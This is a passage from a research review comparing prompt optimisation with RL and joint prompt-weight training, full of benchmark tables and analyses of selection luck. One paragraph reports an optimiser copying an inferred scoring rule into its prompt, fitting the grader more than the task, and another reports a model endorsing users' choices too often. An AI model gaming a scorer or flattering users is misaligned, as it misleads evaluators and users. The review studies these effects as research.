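| MATH-500 | GRPO | 77.5% | 86.6% | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| MATH-500 | BBG | 75.6% | 89.4% | 94.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2025 | Base | 7.4% | 20.9% | 36.9% | 53.3% |
| AIME 2025 | GRPO | 10.8% | 22.6% | 36.2% | 46.7% |
| AIME 2025 | BBG | 9.9% | 26.2% | 46.8% | 63.3% |

The AIME figures at 256 attempts differ by only two to five problems out of 30. Chen and colleagues also followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary RL, although the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. They take this as evidence that RL does add abilities and that the overall decline hides these gains.

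That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so some of these problems were probably already solvable. Chen and colleagues also raised pass@256 above the base model's by training only on problems with no success in eight attempts. This training contains no correct solutions and works by making the observed wrong answers less likely. It may push the model to try more varied approaches without teaching it a new one.

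Another response to Yue and colleagues is to train for longer. NVIDIA reports that prolonged RL could expand the range of problems a model solves, but progress eventually stalled. Its follow-up, BroRL, uses more rollouts to get past the plateau. These results suggest that short RL runs may understate what RL can add.

### New skills from old ones

The best evidence that RL adds abilities comes from tasks that combine several skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues report in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that a model can learn to chain functions during RL when it already knows each one separately. The model had to predict what a series of operations would do to a string of text, according to their blog post on the work.

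*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation for how this could happen. A long solution succeeds only if every step does, so small improvements in each step multiply. If a solution has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time before training, it completes the solution about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises that to 95% per step, it succeeds about once in 13. Before training, even 1,024 attempts would give the model only a 1.5% chance of success, so the problem would look impossible in a pass@k test before training and easy afterwards, although the model had learned no new kind of step.

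Other experiments disagree about when RL produces such combinations:

- *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems made by joining two others, and tested them on problems with three parts. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after RL on ordinary problems.
- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. RL carried over to puzzles with more numbers and to forms of solution absent from training, but some deeply nested forms stayed difficult.
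- *Select and Improve* (2026) found that RL extended two-part problems to longer chains only if the model had first studied some two-part examples. Without them, RL brought no improvement, although the model had all the separate skills.
- *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills and found that they rarely combined them. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases.

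Whether the model had any successes to learn from probably explains the difference. *Composition-RL* included combined problems in training, while *OMEGA* deliberately left them out. In *Select and Improve*, the model trained on combined problems but may have solved too few to learn from.

A controlled experiment makes it harder to argue that the model already had the combined skill before RL. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* used a model whose original training data was fully known and consisted of chains of simple symbol replacements. After RL, the model solved new problems that the original model rarely solved, even when given far more attempts. Training the model on its own successful attempts also helped at first, but the gains then levelled off.

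The dispute was still open in late 2026. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats it as unresolved, and *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that in arithmetic, RL changes a model's final output without reshaping its internal representation of errors. The evidence fits a middle position fairly well. RL can make long combinations of familiar steps reliable enough to count as a new ability, but there is little sign that it creates new steps.

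Even if Yue and colleagues are right, a prompt may still be unable to match RL. Pass@1,024 counts a problem as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts is correct, and someone who knows the answer has to identify that attempt. RL makes the correct answer likely on the first attempt across many problems. No theorem guarantees that a prompt can do the same. Yue and colleagues also tested the base models without worked examples in the prompt, so their results don't show how much prompting could have raised pass@1.

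### Getting more from a frozen model without a prompt

The ceiling J* assumes a fixed sampling method, and changing that method can also improve a frozen model. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power such as 4 and then rescales the probabilities, making likely answers much more likely. The paper reports pass@1 scores similar to RL's, and sometimes better, without any training.

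*Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains that power sampling sharpens the probabilities of whole answers, while lowering the temperature, the usual way to make a model less random, sharpens them one word at a time. Suppose 60% of a model's answers start with A and then split evenly into ten versions, while 40% start with B and always continue the same way. Each A answer has a probability of 6%, and the B answer has 40%. With a power of 4, power sampling picks B over 99% of the time, while sharpening only the first word by the same power picks A 84% of the time.

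The drawback is that the method has to generate and revise many partial answers. *Power-SMC* (2026) reaches similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that power sampling recovered much less of RL's gain. They tested Qwen3-4B-Base and a version of it trained with GRPO. On MATH-500, the base model scored 71.1%, compared with 73.5% with power sampling and 84.4% after RL. On the harder AIME problems, power sampling brought no consistent gain. The researchers limited answers to 8,192 tokens, and power sampling more often ended in repetition or without a final answer, so a longer limit might have helped it.

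Zhang and colleagues then looked for the changes that did matter. On 120 AIME problems, RL had raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They generated each answer with the base model, but used the RL model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's. This replaced only 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain.

The RL model began its answers with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same recovered 35% of the gain from RL. The word seems to start a more careful style of reasoning that the base model could already produce, and an instruction might have the same effect. But most of the gain came from later choices that depended on the problem, and fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" didn't reproduce it. A prompt can include an instruction to check the work, but it is written before the model has made any mistakes.

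Small changes made directly to the weights can also be enough to improve performance on a task. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added small random numbers to all of a model's weights and measured how often this helped. Improvements were rare in small models but common enough in larger ones to find by guessing. A change that helped a larger model with one task often hurt it on others.

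Gan and Isola turned this into a training method called RandOpt, which tries thousands of random changes to a model's weights, keeps the best 50 and lets the resulting models vote on each answer. With the same training compute, it mostly matched or beat PPO and GRPO on models with up to 8 billion parameters. The comparison favours RandOpt because the RL models usually answered only once. Gan and Isola attribute part of the gain to better formatting, so not all of it reflects better reasoning.

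Their result suggests that pretraining brings a large model very close to being good at many tasks, but it doesn't show that a prompt can do the rest. In Petrov and colleagues' counting test, a tiny change to the weights taught the model something that no trained prefix could.

### Which shortfalls can a prompt repair?

A low score can have at least three causes, and a prompt deals with some of them much better than others.

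The model may not know what the task requires. In Yang and Shi's Banking77 task, for example, the original prompt left out the category names. Listing the names in the prompt fixes this completely. RL could eventually teach them too, but only if the model happened to produce them and earn a reward. A prompt can also supply missing facts if they fit in it and the model can use them, as with the processor manual in Agrawal and colleagues' experiments.

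The model may have a skill but rarely use it. On one AIME problem, Zhang and colleagues show the base model adding up two families of solutions without noticing that they overlap, while the RL model checks for overlap and gets the answer right. A prompt can tell the model to look for overlaps, which may be enough if most of the problems need the same check. RL has the advantage when the right check varies from problem to problem and the model occasionally succeeds, because RL can reinforce those successes. The size of the expressiveness gap is probably most uncertain for these rarely used skills.

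The model may also lack the skill altogether, like the small transformer that couldn't count repeated numbers. A prompt can then help only if the task breaks down into steps the model can already do. Ordinary RL is likely to fail too, because it has no successes to reward. Training on worked solutions is more promising. Yue and colleagues found that learning from a stronger model's answers expanded the range of problems a model could solve.

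Long prompts with many examples can reduce the first two shortfalls. Examples show requirements that are hard to put into words, and they help the model work out which of its skills to use. But in the coin experiment, extra examples soon help less. The first ten flips move the prediction from 50% to 25%, and the next ninety move it only to 20.6%. The model never learns about the pair of coins from more flips of the same kind.

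A model may also fail to combine its skills even when the prompt includes examples. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) finds that the model has to recognise that a task combines several skills and match each skill to the right step. Listing the steps explicitly may therefore help more than adding many more examples.

Yu and colleagues prove that an extremely long prompt can make a model give the same answer to different questions of equal length that end in the same token. The prompt length at which this happens depends on the model, and they don't calculate it for any real one, so it may be far beyond what current models accept. At practical lengths, the theory suggests that more examples bring a frozen model closer to its ceiling on tasks it can already do, but gives little reason to expect them to teach it a skill it lacks.

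## On which tasks does prompt optimisation help, and when does it do nothing?

Prompt optimisation helps most when the original prompt leaves out something that the scorer rewards and the model can do when asked. When the model lacks the skill, or already does what a prompt could ask for, the optimiser often returns the original prompt or a worse one.

*Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six optimisation methods outside their developers' own benchmarks, running each three times on four tasks with Claude Haiku. Of the 72 runs, 49% scored below a plain prompt without examples. Success depended heavily on the task, and on one of the four, all six methods beat the plain prompt, by up to 6.8 points.

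*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) found no average gain from prompt optimisation with GPT-4o-mini, an older model. On six datasets with 200 test questions each, the original prompts averaged 74.5%, while an optimiser that rewrote the prompt after errors averaged 74.0% to 74.3%. Adding 100 to 300 solved examples to the prompt raised the average to 76.9% to 77.8%.

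### Better formatting on MATH-500, no gain on HotpotQA

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* tested GEPA and SkillOpt on two reasoning models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. SkillOpt edits a file of written advice that goes into the prompt, and keeps an edit only if it raises the score on a separate set of questions. Both optimisers started from one line of instruction and used Claude Opus 4.8 to propose changes. For comparison, the experimenters also wrote a prompt by hand. The MATH-500 scores are the percentage of 250 competition problems answered correctly, and the HotpotQA scores are F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, on 500 questions:

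| Test | Model | One-line prompt | GEPA | SkillOpt | Handwritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 85.2 | 90.8 | 85.6 | 87.2 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3.8-27B | 82.8 | 90.4 | 86.4 | 86.8 |
| HotpotQA | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.5 | 80.9 | 75.3 | 79.4 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3.8-27B | 82.2 | 82.2 | 78.9 | 79.7 |

GEPA's gains on MATH-500 are too large to be luck in the choice of test questions, but they don't show that the models became better at mathematics. With GEPA's prompt, 18 of DeepSeek's answers changed from being marked wrong to being marked right, and four changed from right to wrong. On 12 of the 18, the model had previously used up its 4,096 tokens without giving a final answer in the required box. On the other six, its old answer was correct but in a form the scorer rejected, such as 106 instead of 106°. GEPA's prompt told the model to write only the boxed answer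 and listed formatting conventions of this kind. The experimenters found no case in which the prompt had corrected faulty mathematics, although they couldn't inspect the reasoning behind the 12 unfinished answers. They didn't check Qwen3.8-27B's answers in this way, so the cause of its 22 gains and three losses is unknown.

On HotpotQA, GEPA's search with Qwen3.8-27B ended with the one-line prompt it started from, so all 500 answers were unchanged. GEPA found a new prompt for DeepSeek, but it made no measurable difference. SkillOpt made both models worse. One of its edits added an instruction for DeepSeek to include qualifiers, as in "8,211 at the 2010 census" instead of "8,211", and the extra words may have lowered the overlap score.

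Agrawal and colleagues did find that GEPA raised HotpotQA scores by 20 points, but on a different version of the task. Their system had to search Wikipedia, and its prompt barely explained what the second query was for. Here the model only had to read ten supplied paragraphs, which included the two it needed, and give a short answer. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), GEPA also brought no improvement on questions with ten supplied paragraphs. Both GEPA and another optimiser, OPRO, returned the starting prompt, "You are a helpful assistant." MIPROv2 wrote a 60-word prompt that scored about 3 points lower. A gain on one version of a benchmark therefore does not reliably predict a gain on another version in which the prompt controls a different part of the work.

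### Routing queries with small models

*Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing* (Šléher, Brach and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on a task that many companies have. The model sends each query to the legal, financial or healthcare service, or rejects it as unsafe or off-topic. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on valid queries and accuracy on queries the model should reject, so a model can't do well by rejecting everything.

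They compared four kinds of prompt on seven models. One was a plain prompt, and another put the task into the standard format of DSPy, a programming framework for language models, without any search. The few-shot method searched for a good set of up to six solved examples. GEPA started from the few-shot prompt and used GPT-5.4 to improve it:

| Model | Plain prompt | DSPy format | Few-shot | GEPA |
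|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 94.6 | 93.6 | **95.7** | 95.6 |
| Granite 4 Tiny 7B | 54.3 | **83.1** | 78.7 | 81.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 81.8 | 78.0 | **90.9** | 82.9 |
| Gemma 4 E2B 5B | 93.8 | 89.7 | **94.2** | 89.9 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | **93.0** | 92.5 | 92.5 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | **90.6** | 80.6 | 70.4 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 60.4 | 20.2 | **67.8** | 48.9 |

GEPA was not the best method for any of the seven models, and for four of them it did worse than the plain prompt. Few-shot prompts were best for four of the seven. This is still a success for prompt optimisation because the few-shot method also searches automatically, though its search is much simpler than GEPA's.

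The largest gains came in models that rejected too many valid queries. With the plain prompt, Granite correctly rejected 99.8% of unsuitable queries but sent only 37.3% of valid ones to the right service. Solved examples raised correct routing to 94.9% but lowered correct rejection to 67.2%. Šléher and colleagues think Granite already had enough knowledge of the subjects, and that the examples got it to choose one of the allowed labels.

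GEPA ran on its lightest setting with 30 validation queries, so it might have done better on a heavier one. Few-shot search used even fewer examples, however, so GEPA wasn't at a disadvantage on data. Each result comes from a single run.

### A target that GEPA never moved towards

Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, wanted Qwen3-8B to side with users less often when giving personal advice. Of the model's answers that took a clear position, 82.6% endorsed what the user had done, compared with a rate of 51.3% in human answers to similar questions.

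GEPA failed to improve the prompt under either of two objectives. The first rewarded each answer for taking the same position as a person's answer to the same question, and GEPA accepted no revisions in about 8,000 scored attempts. The second rewarded the model for bringing its overall endorsement rate closer to the human rate, and the search stopped after ten proposed prompts, none of which scored better than the original.

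Training the weights with a method called PlurPO reduced the rate to 48.9%. The model simulates the other people affected by the user's situation and predicts whether each of them would accept a given answer. Training then favours answers that everyone accepts over answers that someone rejects. PlurPO is preference optimisation with LoRA, not RL, so the result shows only that changing the weights could reach a target that GEPA missed.

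PlurPO also needed tuning to get so close to the human rate. On separate data, the endorsement rate ranged from 33% to 80% depending on one training setting, which the team chose with reference to the human rate. Another attempt at weight training, this time directly on the positions in human answers, raised the rate to 89.4%.

GEPA's search was probably at least part of the problem, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe adding "Be critical" to the user's message as surprisingly effective. The feedback may not have helped either. Reasonable people can take opposite positions on the same dilemma, so a mismatch with one person's answer gives little information about what to change in the prompt.

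### What do the successes have in common?

The clearest predictor of whether prompt optimisation will help is how much of the error comes from requirements that the prompt doesn't state. On MATH-500 these were the box and the answer conventions. A good starting prompt leaves much less room for improvement. In a pilot, the two-model study started from a carefully written HotpotQA prompt, and GEPA returned it unchanged while SkillOpt rejected all 20 proposed edits. In *MAGE* (2026), with 30 training examples, a fixed prompt for step-by-step mathematics scored 70.0% and beat every reflective optimiser in the comparison. A handwritten prompt can still be improved, however. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) used GEPA on the instructions for a model that reviews another model's tool calls. The instructions grew from 358 to 1,599 tokens, and accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.5% on one part of the test and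 from 87.6% to 90.4% on another.

Some errors can't be fixed by a better prompt. On HoVer, the optimiser in *FAPO* (2026) traced the failures to a search step that didn't retrieve enough documents, and had to change the system itself. *Compile as Hypothesis* (Yang and Li, 2026) limited a model to 150 output tokens and found that none of six ways of writing the prompt helped. DeepSeek's unfinished answers on MATH-500 were different because the model had enough room to answer if it wrote less. Yang and Li also tried GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, where GEPA ran for 28 rounds without accepting a new prompt. On 60 AIME problems, their model already got every answer right, so a new prompt couldn't raise its score.

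The feedback also has to show what to change. The two-model study suggests that this is why GEPA did better on MATH-500 than on HotpotQA. A rejected "106" next to the reference "106°" points to a rule that applies to many problems. On HotpotQA, one sensible answer can lose points for being a word longer than the reference, and the next for being a word shorter. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because the two tasks also differed in budget and difficulty.

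Very informative feedback can lead an optimiser to fit the scorer as well as learn the task. Yang and Li found that GEPA raised the score on a financial analysis task with GPT-6 from 0.70 to 0.89. GEPA's prompt contained part of the scoring guide, which it had inferred from the feedback, including the warning that "violations score zero". They attribute about a quarter of the gain to this. The estimate is rough because their breakdown accounts for a gain of 0.14 rather than 0.19, and their usual test set had only 20 examples.

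For some tasks, an optimiser doesn't need to read failures. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) tested a method that shows a model a few random examples, has it write a prompt, and repeats this with new examples, keeping whichever prompt scores best. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the method matched GEPA's average on the six tasks from the GEPA paper while using 55% fewer rollouts. It did well on IFBench and PUPA, where the main difficulty is following instructions precisely. GEPA was 6 points better on HotpotQA and led on LiveBench-Math. The tie comes from one seed and includes a longer run on HoVer after a short one had done poorly. Still, the result suggests that good guesses and a reliable scorer account for much of what prompt optimisers achieve on instruction-following tasks.

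The model must also be able to follow the new instructions. In the routing study, switching to DSPy's format alone raised Granite's score by 29 points and lowered the smallest Qwen model's by 40. When a model is this sensitive to presentation, a longer and more precise prompt can easily make results worse. Stronger models follow instructions better but need fewer of them. Prompt optimisation therefore helps most when a model reliably meets a requirement that the prompt spells out but would otherwise miss it.

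The kind of instruction seems to matter too, though the evidence is thin. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) analysed about 20,000 comparisons between successive prompts from three optimisation frameworks. On tasks that involve a sequence of steps, edits that asked the model to monitor its own reasoning were associated with gains of about 6 points, and edits that added irrelevant material with losses of the same size. Only these two of the 60 associations tested survived correction for multiple testing. The optimisers chose the edits, so the analysis can't establish that the edits caused the gains or losses.

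### Can the scores tell a good prompt from a bad one?

An optimiser can only choose well if a better prompt visibly scores better. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, measure whether it does by splitting the variation in scores into two parts. Suppose N prompts each produce M answers to one question. Prompt n has a true success rate p_n, and p̄ is the average of those rates. The expected variance of the N measured scores is:

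(N − 1)/N × average of p_n(1 − p_n)/M + average of (p_n − p̄)²

The first term is noise from the model sampling its answers at random. The second is the signal, the real differences between prompts. If two prompts have true success rates of 45% and 55% and each produces 30 answers, the noise term is 0.0041 and the signal term is 0.0025. The two terms become equal at about 50 answers per prompt.

Gao and colleagues compared 16 prompts on two tasks with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and found that the signal was larger than the noise on IFBench but smaller on AIME. Consistent with this, GEPA raised the IFBench score from 35.0% to 39.1% but did not improve AIME 2025, where it scored 46.9% compared with 47.0% for the original prompt. Prompts written by a model they trained with RL scored 39.5% on IFBench and 47.2% on AIME.

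More training questions can make it harder to tell which prompt is better. If a model solves question A 90% of the time and question B 10% of the time with one prompt, and the reverse with another, either question alone would separate the prompts clearly, but both average 50% on the pair. On AIME, different prompts worked better on different problems, so as Gao and colleagues added problems, the differences between prompts' average scores shrank faster than the noise. On IFBench, a prompt that helped with one request usually helped with others, and the ratio of these differences to the noise stayed about the same.

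They therefore looked for small sets of questions on which prompts' scores differ most. Training the prompt writer on just two AIME 2024 problems raised AIME 2025 accuracy to 54.0%, and AIME 2026 accuracy from 54.4% to 62.2%. The winning prompt contained no mathematics and told the model to think aloud without editing itself. Both GEPA and RL on the full set of 30 problems had missed this better prompt.

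The method has limits. A different pair of problems gave less than half the AIME 2025 gain, single problems led to overfitting, and the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B improved by only about a point on AIME 2025. Using fewer questions made the results worse on IFBench. GEPA gained nothing even with the two best problems, so choosing good questions wasn't enough. Measuring the variation also takes many rollouts. The AIME analysis used 61,440 (16 prompts × 30 problems × 128 answers), more than twice as many as GRPO's HotpotQA run.

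### Is the prompt writer the bottleneck?

An optimiser might also fail because the model that writes its prompts isn't good at it. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) tested this by training a 9-billion-parameter model to write prompts for another model, gpt-oss-20b. The writer reads ten attempts by gpt-oss-20b and then writes a prompt for it. GRPO trains the writer, with a reward based on how well gpt-oss-20b does with that prompt, while gpt-oss-20b stays frozen.

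They trained a separate writer for each of three benchmarks: Enigmata (puzzles), BIG-Bench Extra Hard (difficult reasoning) and PlanBench (stacking blocks). JustLogic, a test of deduction, played no part in training. The GEPA runs used GPT-5.6 Sol as the reflecting model:

| Source of the prompt | Enigmata | BIG-Bench Extra Hard | PlanBench | JustLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 34.8% | 15.3% | 5.2% | 48.4% |
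| 9B writer, untrained | 40.3% | 19.7% | 22.3% | 50.0% |
| 9B writer, trained | 51.6% | 27.5% | 46.6% | 53.0–54.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.8% | 23.0% | 43.5% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.4% | 22.2% | 58.1% | 55.4% |
| GEPA | below 51.6% | below 27.5% | 50.8% | 65.5% |

On Enigmata and BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the model that writes the prompts looks like a bottleneck. A small trained model wrote better prompts than two frontier models, and beat GEPA even though GEPA could test its prompts on validation questions first. Searching helped more on PlanBench and JustLogic, where GEPA scored 6 to 7 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote its prompts in a single attempt.

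Singhal and colleagues chose benchmarks on which gpt-oss-20b improves when it reasons for longer, and trained only on questions where good prompts did better than bad ones. Their results are therefore weak evidence about tasks on which no prompt makes much difference. On AIME, where such differences were hard to detect, the writer that Gao and colleagues trained on all 30 problems learned nothing useful. *Learning to Ask May Be Better Than Learning to Answer* reports the same pattern. Its writer, trained by GRPO for a frozen search agent, raised F1 on HotpotQA by 11 points but did little for direct mathematical reasoning.

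Training a writer also gives up most of prompt optimisation's saving in rollouts. In *RLPE*, each writer produced 12,800 prompts during training. If gpt-oss-20b answered the same ten questions with each prompt, training a writer took up to 128,000 attempts. Using this many attempts makes more sense if the writer can be reused on other tasks, but on JustLogic the trained writers were only 3 to 4 points better than the untrained one.

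### How luck makes a prompt look better than it is

Prompt optimisation will usually appear to improve accuracy even when the choice of prompt makes no difference. Suppose 20 candidate prompts all have a true accuracy of 50%, and each is tested on its own random set of 50 validation questions. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or 7.1 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best prompt's validation score will be about 13 points too high, at around 63%, and the prompt will score around 50% on new questions.

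Optimisers normally score every candidate on the same questions, which reduces this effect. An easy set of questions raises all the scores together, so only the questions on which candidates differ can put one ahead of another. If each pair of the 20 prompts disagrees on a fifth of the questions, the winner's expected advantage from luck falls from 13 points to about 8, and it falls to zero if they all agree on every question.

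The two-model study estimated how much luck could explain in its own DeepSeek runs. The experimenters took the question-by-question differences between the chosen prompt and the original, removed the average gain, and flipped the signs at random to imitate candidates that were no better. They then kept the best of as many imitation candidates as the optimiser had tested, and repeated this 20,000 times:

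| Run | Validation questions | Candidates | Gain on validation | Typical gain from luck | Luck exceeds this 5% of the time | Change on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 100 | 9 | +1.3 | 2.6 | 4.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | 20 | +0.8 | 5.9 | 9.1 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 50 | 20 | +6.0 | 6.2 | 9.8 | +0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 100 | 3 | +6.0 | 1.9 | 4.9 | +4.4 |

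(The GEPA rows use a score that combines correctness, format and completed requests.)

GEPA's gain on MATH-500 was the only one larger than luck would usually produce, and the only one that clearly carried over to new questions. SkillOpt's validation gain on the same benchmark was just as large, but it had tested more candidates on fewer questions, which makes a large gain by luck more likely. The simulation is only a rough guide, because real candidates descend from one another and so aren't independent.

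A held-out test removes this bias, unless the experimenter then uses the test scores to pick a winner. Repeating the whole search guards against judging an optimiser by one lucky or unlucky run. In the two-model study, three of the four searches with Qwen3.8-27B ended with different text when repeated. On HotpotQA, SkillOpt's advice lowered F1 by 0.3 points in the first run and by 3.2 in the second, even though its score on the questions used for selection had risen by 15.6 points in the second run.

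## Does it help to optimise prompts and weights together?

Methods that optimise prompts and weights together have scored higher than RL alone in most published tests, typically by 2 to 8 points. Optimising the prompt once before RL gives the model a head start, but RL alone caught up in the longest experiments. Revising the prompts throughout training led to scores that RL alone didn't reach.

### From taking turns to training together

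Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*, proposed a method called BetterTogether, which alternates between optimising prompts and optimising weights. Their prompt optimiser searched for good sets of solved examples to include in the prompt. They trained the weights by supervised fine-tuning on the model's own successful runs. Before training on a run, they replaced the optimised prompt with a plain one, so the model learned to produce the same output without the examples.

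The experiments compared three orders: prompts then weights, weights then prompts, and prompts, weights, then prompts again. They used three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA, school mathematics and Iris, which involves classifying flowers by their measurements. In seven of the nine model-task pairs, the best combination beat every method that changed only prompts or only weights. But in five of those seven the margin was 1.5 points or less, and no order was consistently best. On Iris, which had only 50 training examples, fine-tuning Mistral-7B after prompt optimisation lowered its accuracy from 57.3% to 30.7%.

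*ClusterFewshot* (2026) repeated the experiment with a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found less benefit. In one test, the paper's own prompt optimiser averaged 87.8% without fine-tuning and 87.9% after it. With MIPROv2, the average fell from 84.8% to 83.1% when the model was fine-tuned first.

In *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs*, Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2025) replaced the fine-tuning with RL. This required mmGRPO, their version of GRPO for compound systems. mmGRPO runs the system 12 times on a question and groups corresponding calls, such as the second search query of every run. Each call receives the final score of its run. They first optimised the prompts with MIPROv2, then trained the weights with the prompts held fixed.

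Combining prompt optimisation with RL gave the highest average score over three tasks and two models, at 73.4%, compared with 71.2% for RL alone, 70.0% for prompt optimisation alone and 66.3% for the original systems. Prompt optimisation took 1.4 hours on one GPU and RL took 18.7 hours on two, so adding the prompt step to RL increased GPU time by less than 4%.

Most of the combination's lead over RL came from a few cases. On HoVer with Llama-3.1-8B, RL alone raised the score only from 59.5% to 60.2%, while RL with an optimised prompt reached 68.3%. Ziems and colleagues suggest that the prompt produced better early attempts for RL to learn from. With Qwen3-8B, the combination was half a point ahead of RL on HoVer and 2.2 points behind it on the privacy task, PUPA. Ziems and colleagues later improved their RL recipe by grouping whole runs instead of single calls, changing the loss and tuning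 the batch sizes. The new recipe scored 75.3% on HoVer with Qwen3-8B, compared with the combination's 71.5%. A good prompt may therefore have compensated for weak RL in some of the earlier runs.

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, went further and revised the prompts while RL was running. In their method, E-SPL, the model attempts each problem five times under each of three prompts. E-SPL computes advantages by comparing each attempt only with others made under the same prompt. It also ranks the prompts by average score and uses the rankings to update each prompt's skill rating, which guides the choice of prompts for later steps. A frozen copy of the original model then reads the top-ranked prompt's attempts and edits that prompt. E-SPL needs no separate validation because it ranks prompts on the rollouts that RL already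 generates.

The mathematics results are for DeepSeek-V3.1 and the search results for gpt-oss-120b:

| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | BeyondAIME | Wikipedia search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.6% | 39.3% | 36.5% | – |
| Prompts only | 57.3% | 48.6% | 40.0% | 34.0% |
| GRPO, 5 attempts per problem | 56.3% | 50.0% | 38.8% | 44.2% |
| GRPO, 15 attempts per problem | – | 50.5% | 39.2% | – |
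| Prompts first, then RL | 58.1% | – | – | – |
| E-SPL, 15 attempts per problem | 60.6% | 52.7% | 45.1% | 48.6% |

(HMMT is another American mathematics competition, and BeyondAIME is a set of problems at least as hard as the AIME's.)

The strongest result is on BeyondAIME, where E-SPL averaged 44.8% over three runs, 5.6 points above GRPO with the same number of attempts. The other results are less certain because most come from single runs on small tests. The lead over RL on AIME 2025 is little more than one problem out of 30, and the lead on the search task is about three questions out of 64.

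### How Fast-Slow Training works

*Learning, Fast and Slow* describes a closely related method, Fast-Slow Training. The "fast" part is the prompt, which can change completely in a few minutes, and the "slow" part is the weights. In the main experiments, one cycle goes like this:

1. Fetch the problems for the next six RL steps.
2. Run GEPA on some or all of those problems, using the current version of the model for the attempts and GPT-5.2 to propose edits. The search starts from the previous cycle's prompts.
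3. Keep several prompts from the Pareto front, eight on CodeIO and HoVer-hard and four on mathematics. These prompts do well on different problems.
4. For each problem, divide the attempts equally among the prompts. With eight prompts and eight attempts, each prompt gets one.
5. Put all the attempts at a problem in one group, compute their advantages from the group's shared mean and standard deviation, and update the weights.
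6. After six updates, start again with the changed model.

The shared group in step 5 gives RL a signal that separate groups would not provide. Suppose a model attempts a problem four times under prompt A and succeeds every time, then four times under prompt B and fails every time. If each prompt has its own group, all the rewards in a group are equal, so every advantage is zero. In a shared group, the rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the attempts under A get an advantage of +1 and those under B get −1. With one attempt per prompt, each separate group would contain only one attempt, with no others to compare it to.

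It isn't clear that shared groups are better than separate ones when both are possible. On CodeIO with two prompts, shared groups reached 40.7% after 500 steps, compared with 39.3% for separate groups and 39.7% for RL alone. On HoVer-hard, separate groups scored slightly higher, at 20.5% against 19.8%. E-SPL also improved on RL while using separate groups.

GEPA's settings made a larger difference. With its original settings, which allow complete rewrites and keep one prompt, joint training on CodeIO scored 39.9% after 500 steps, almost the same as RL. Asking for small edits instead, with half the search budget, raised this to 41.1%, and keeping eight prompts raised it to 42.8%. *Learning, Fast and Slow* suggests that full rewrites discard instructions the model has already adapted to.

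### Faster learning and higher scores

Joint training reached RL's best score in a third as many steps on CodeIO and HoVer-hard, and in about 70% as many on mathematics. It then kept improving. On CodeIO it scored 43.7% after 1,100 steps, compared with 41.4% for RL, and on HoVer-hard its best checkpoint scored 22.9%, compared with 19.7%.

Joint training was also faster than RL with a larger model and with a less exact reward. With Qwen3-32B, it matched RL's best HoVer-hard score after 140 steps instead of 280. On medical questions, where a language model graded the answers against a checklist, RL needed 1.7 times as many steps as joint training with Qwen3-4B and 1.2 times as many with OLMo-3-7B. These speedups may be smaller because a grader's score is noisier than an automatic check of the answer.

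The size of the gain in accuracy is less certain. On HoVer-hard, one version with four prompts scored 19.8%, no better than RL, while a single prompt scored 20.8% and eight scored 21.9%. This unevenness suggests that luck or small changes in settings can move the result by a point or more. The experimenters also compared settings using the same kind of held-out scores as the headline results, so choosing the best version may have slightly inflated its score.

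### Are the gains in the prompt or the weights?

To see where the improvement came from, the experimenters combined the original and trained weights with different prompts:

| Weights | Prompt | HoVer-hard | CodeIO |
|---|---|---|---|
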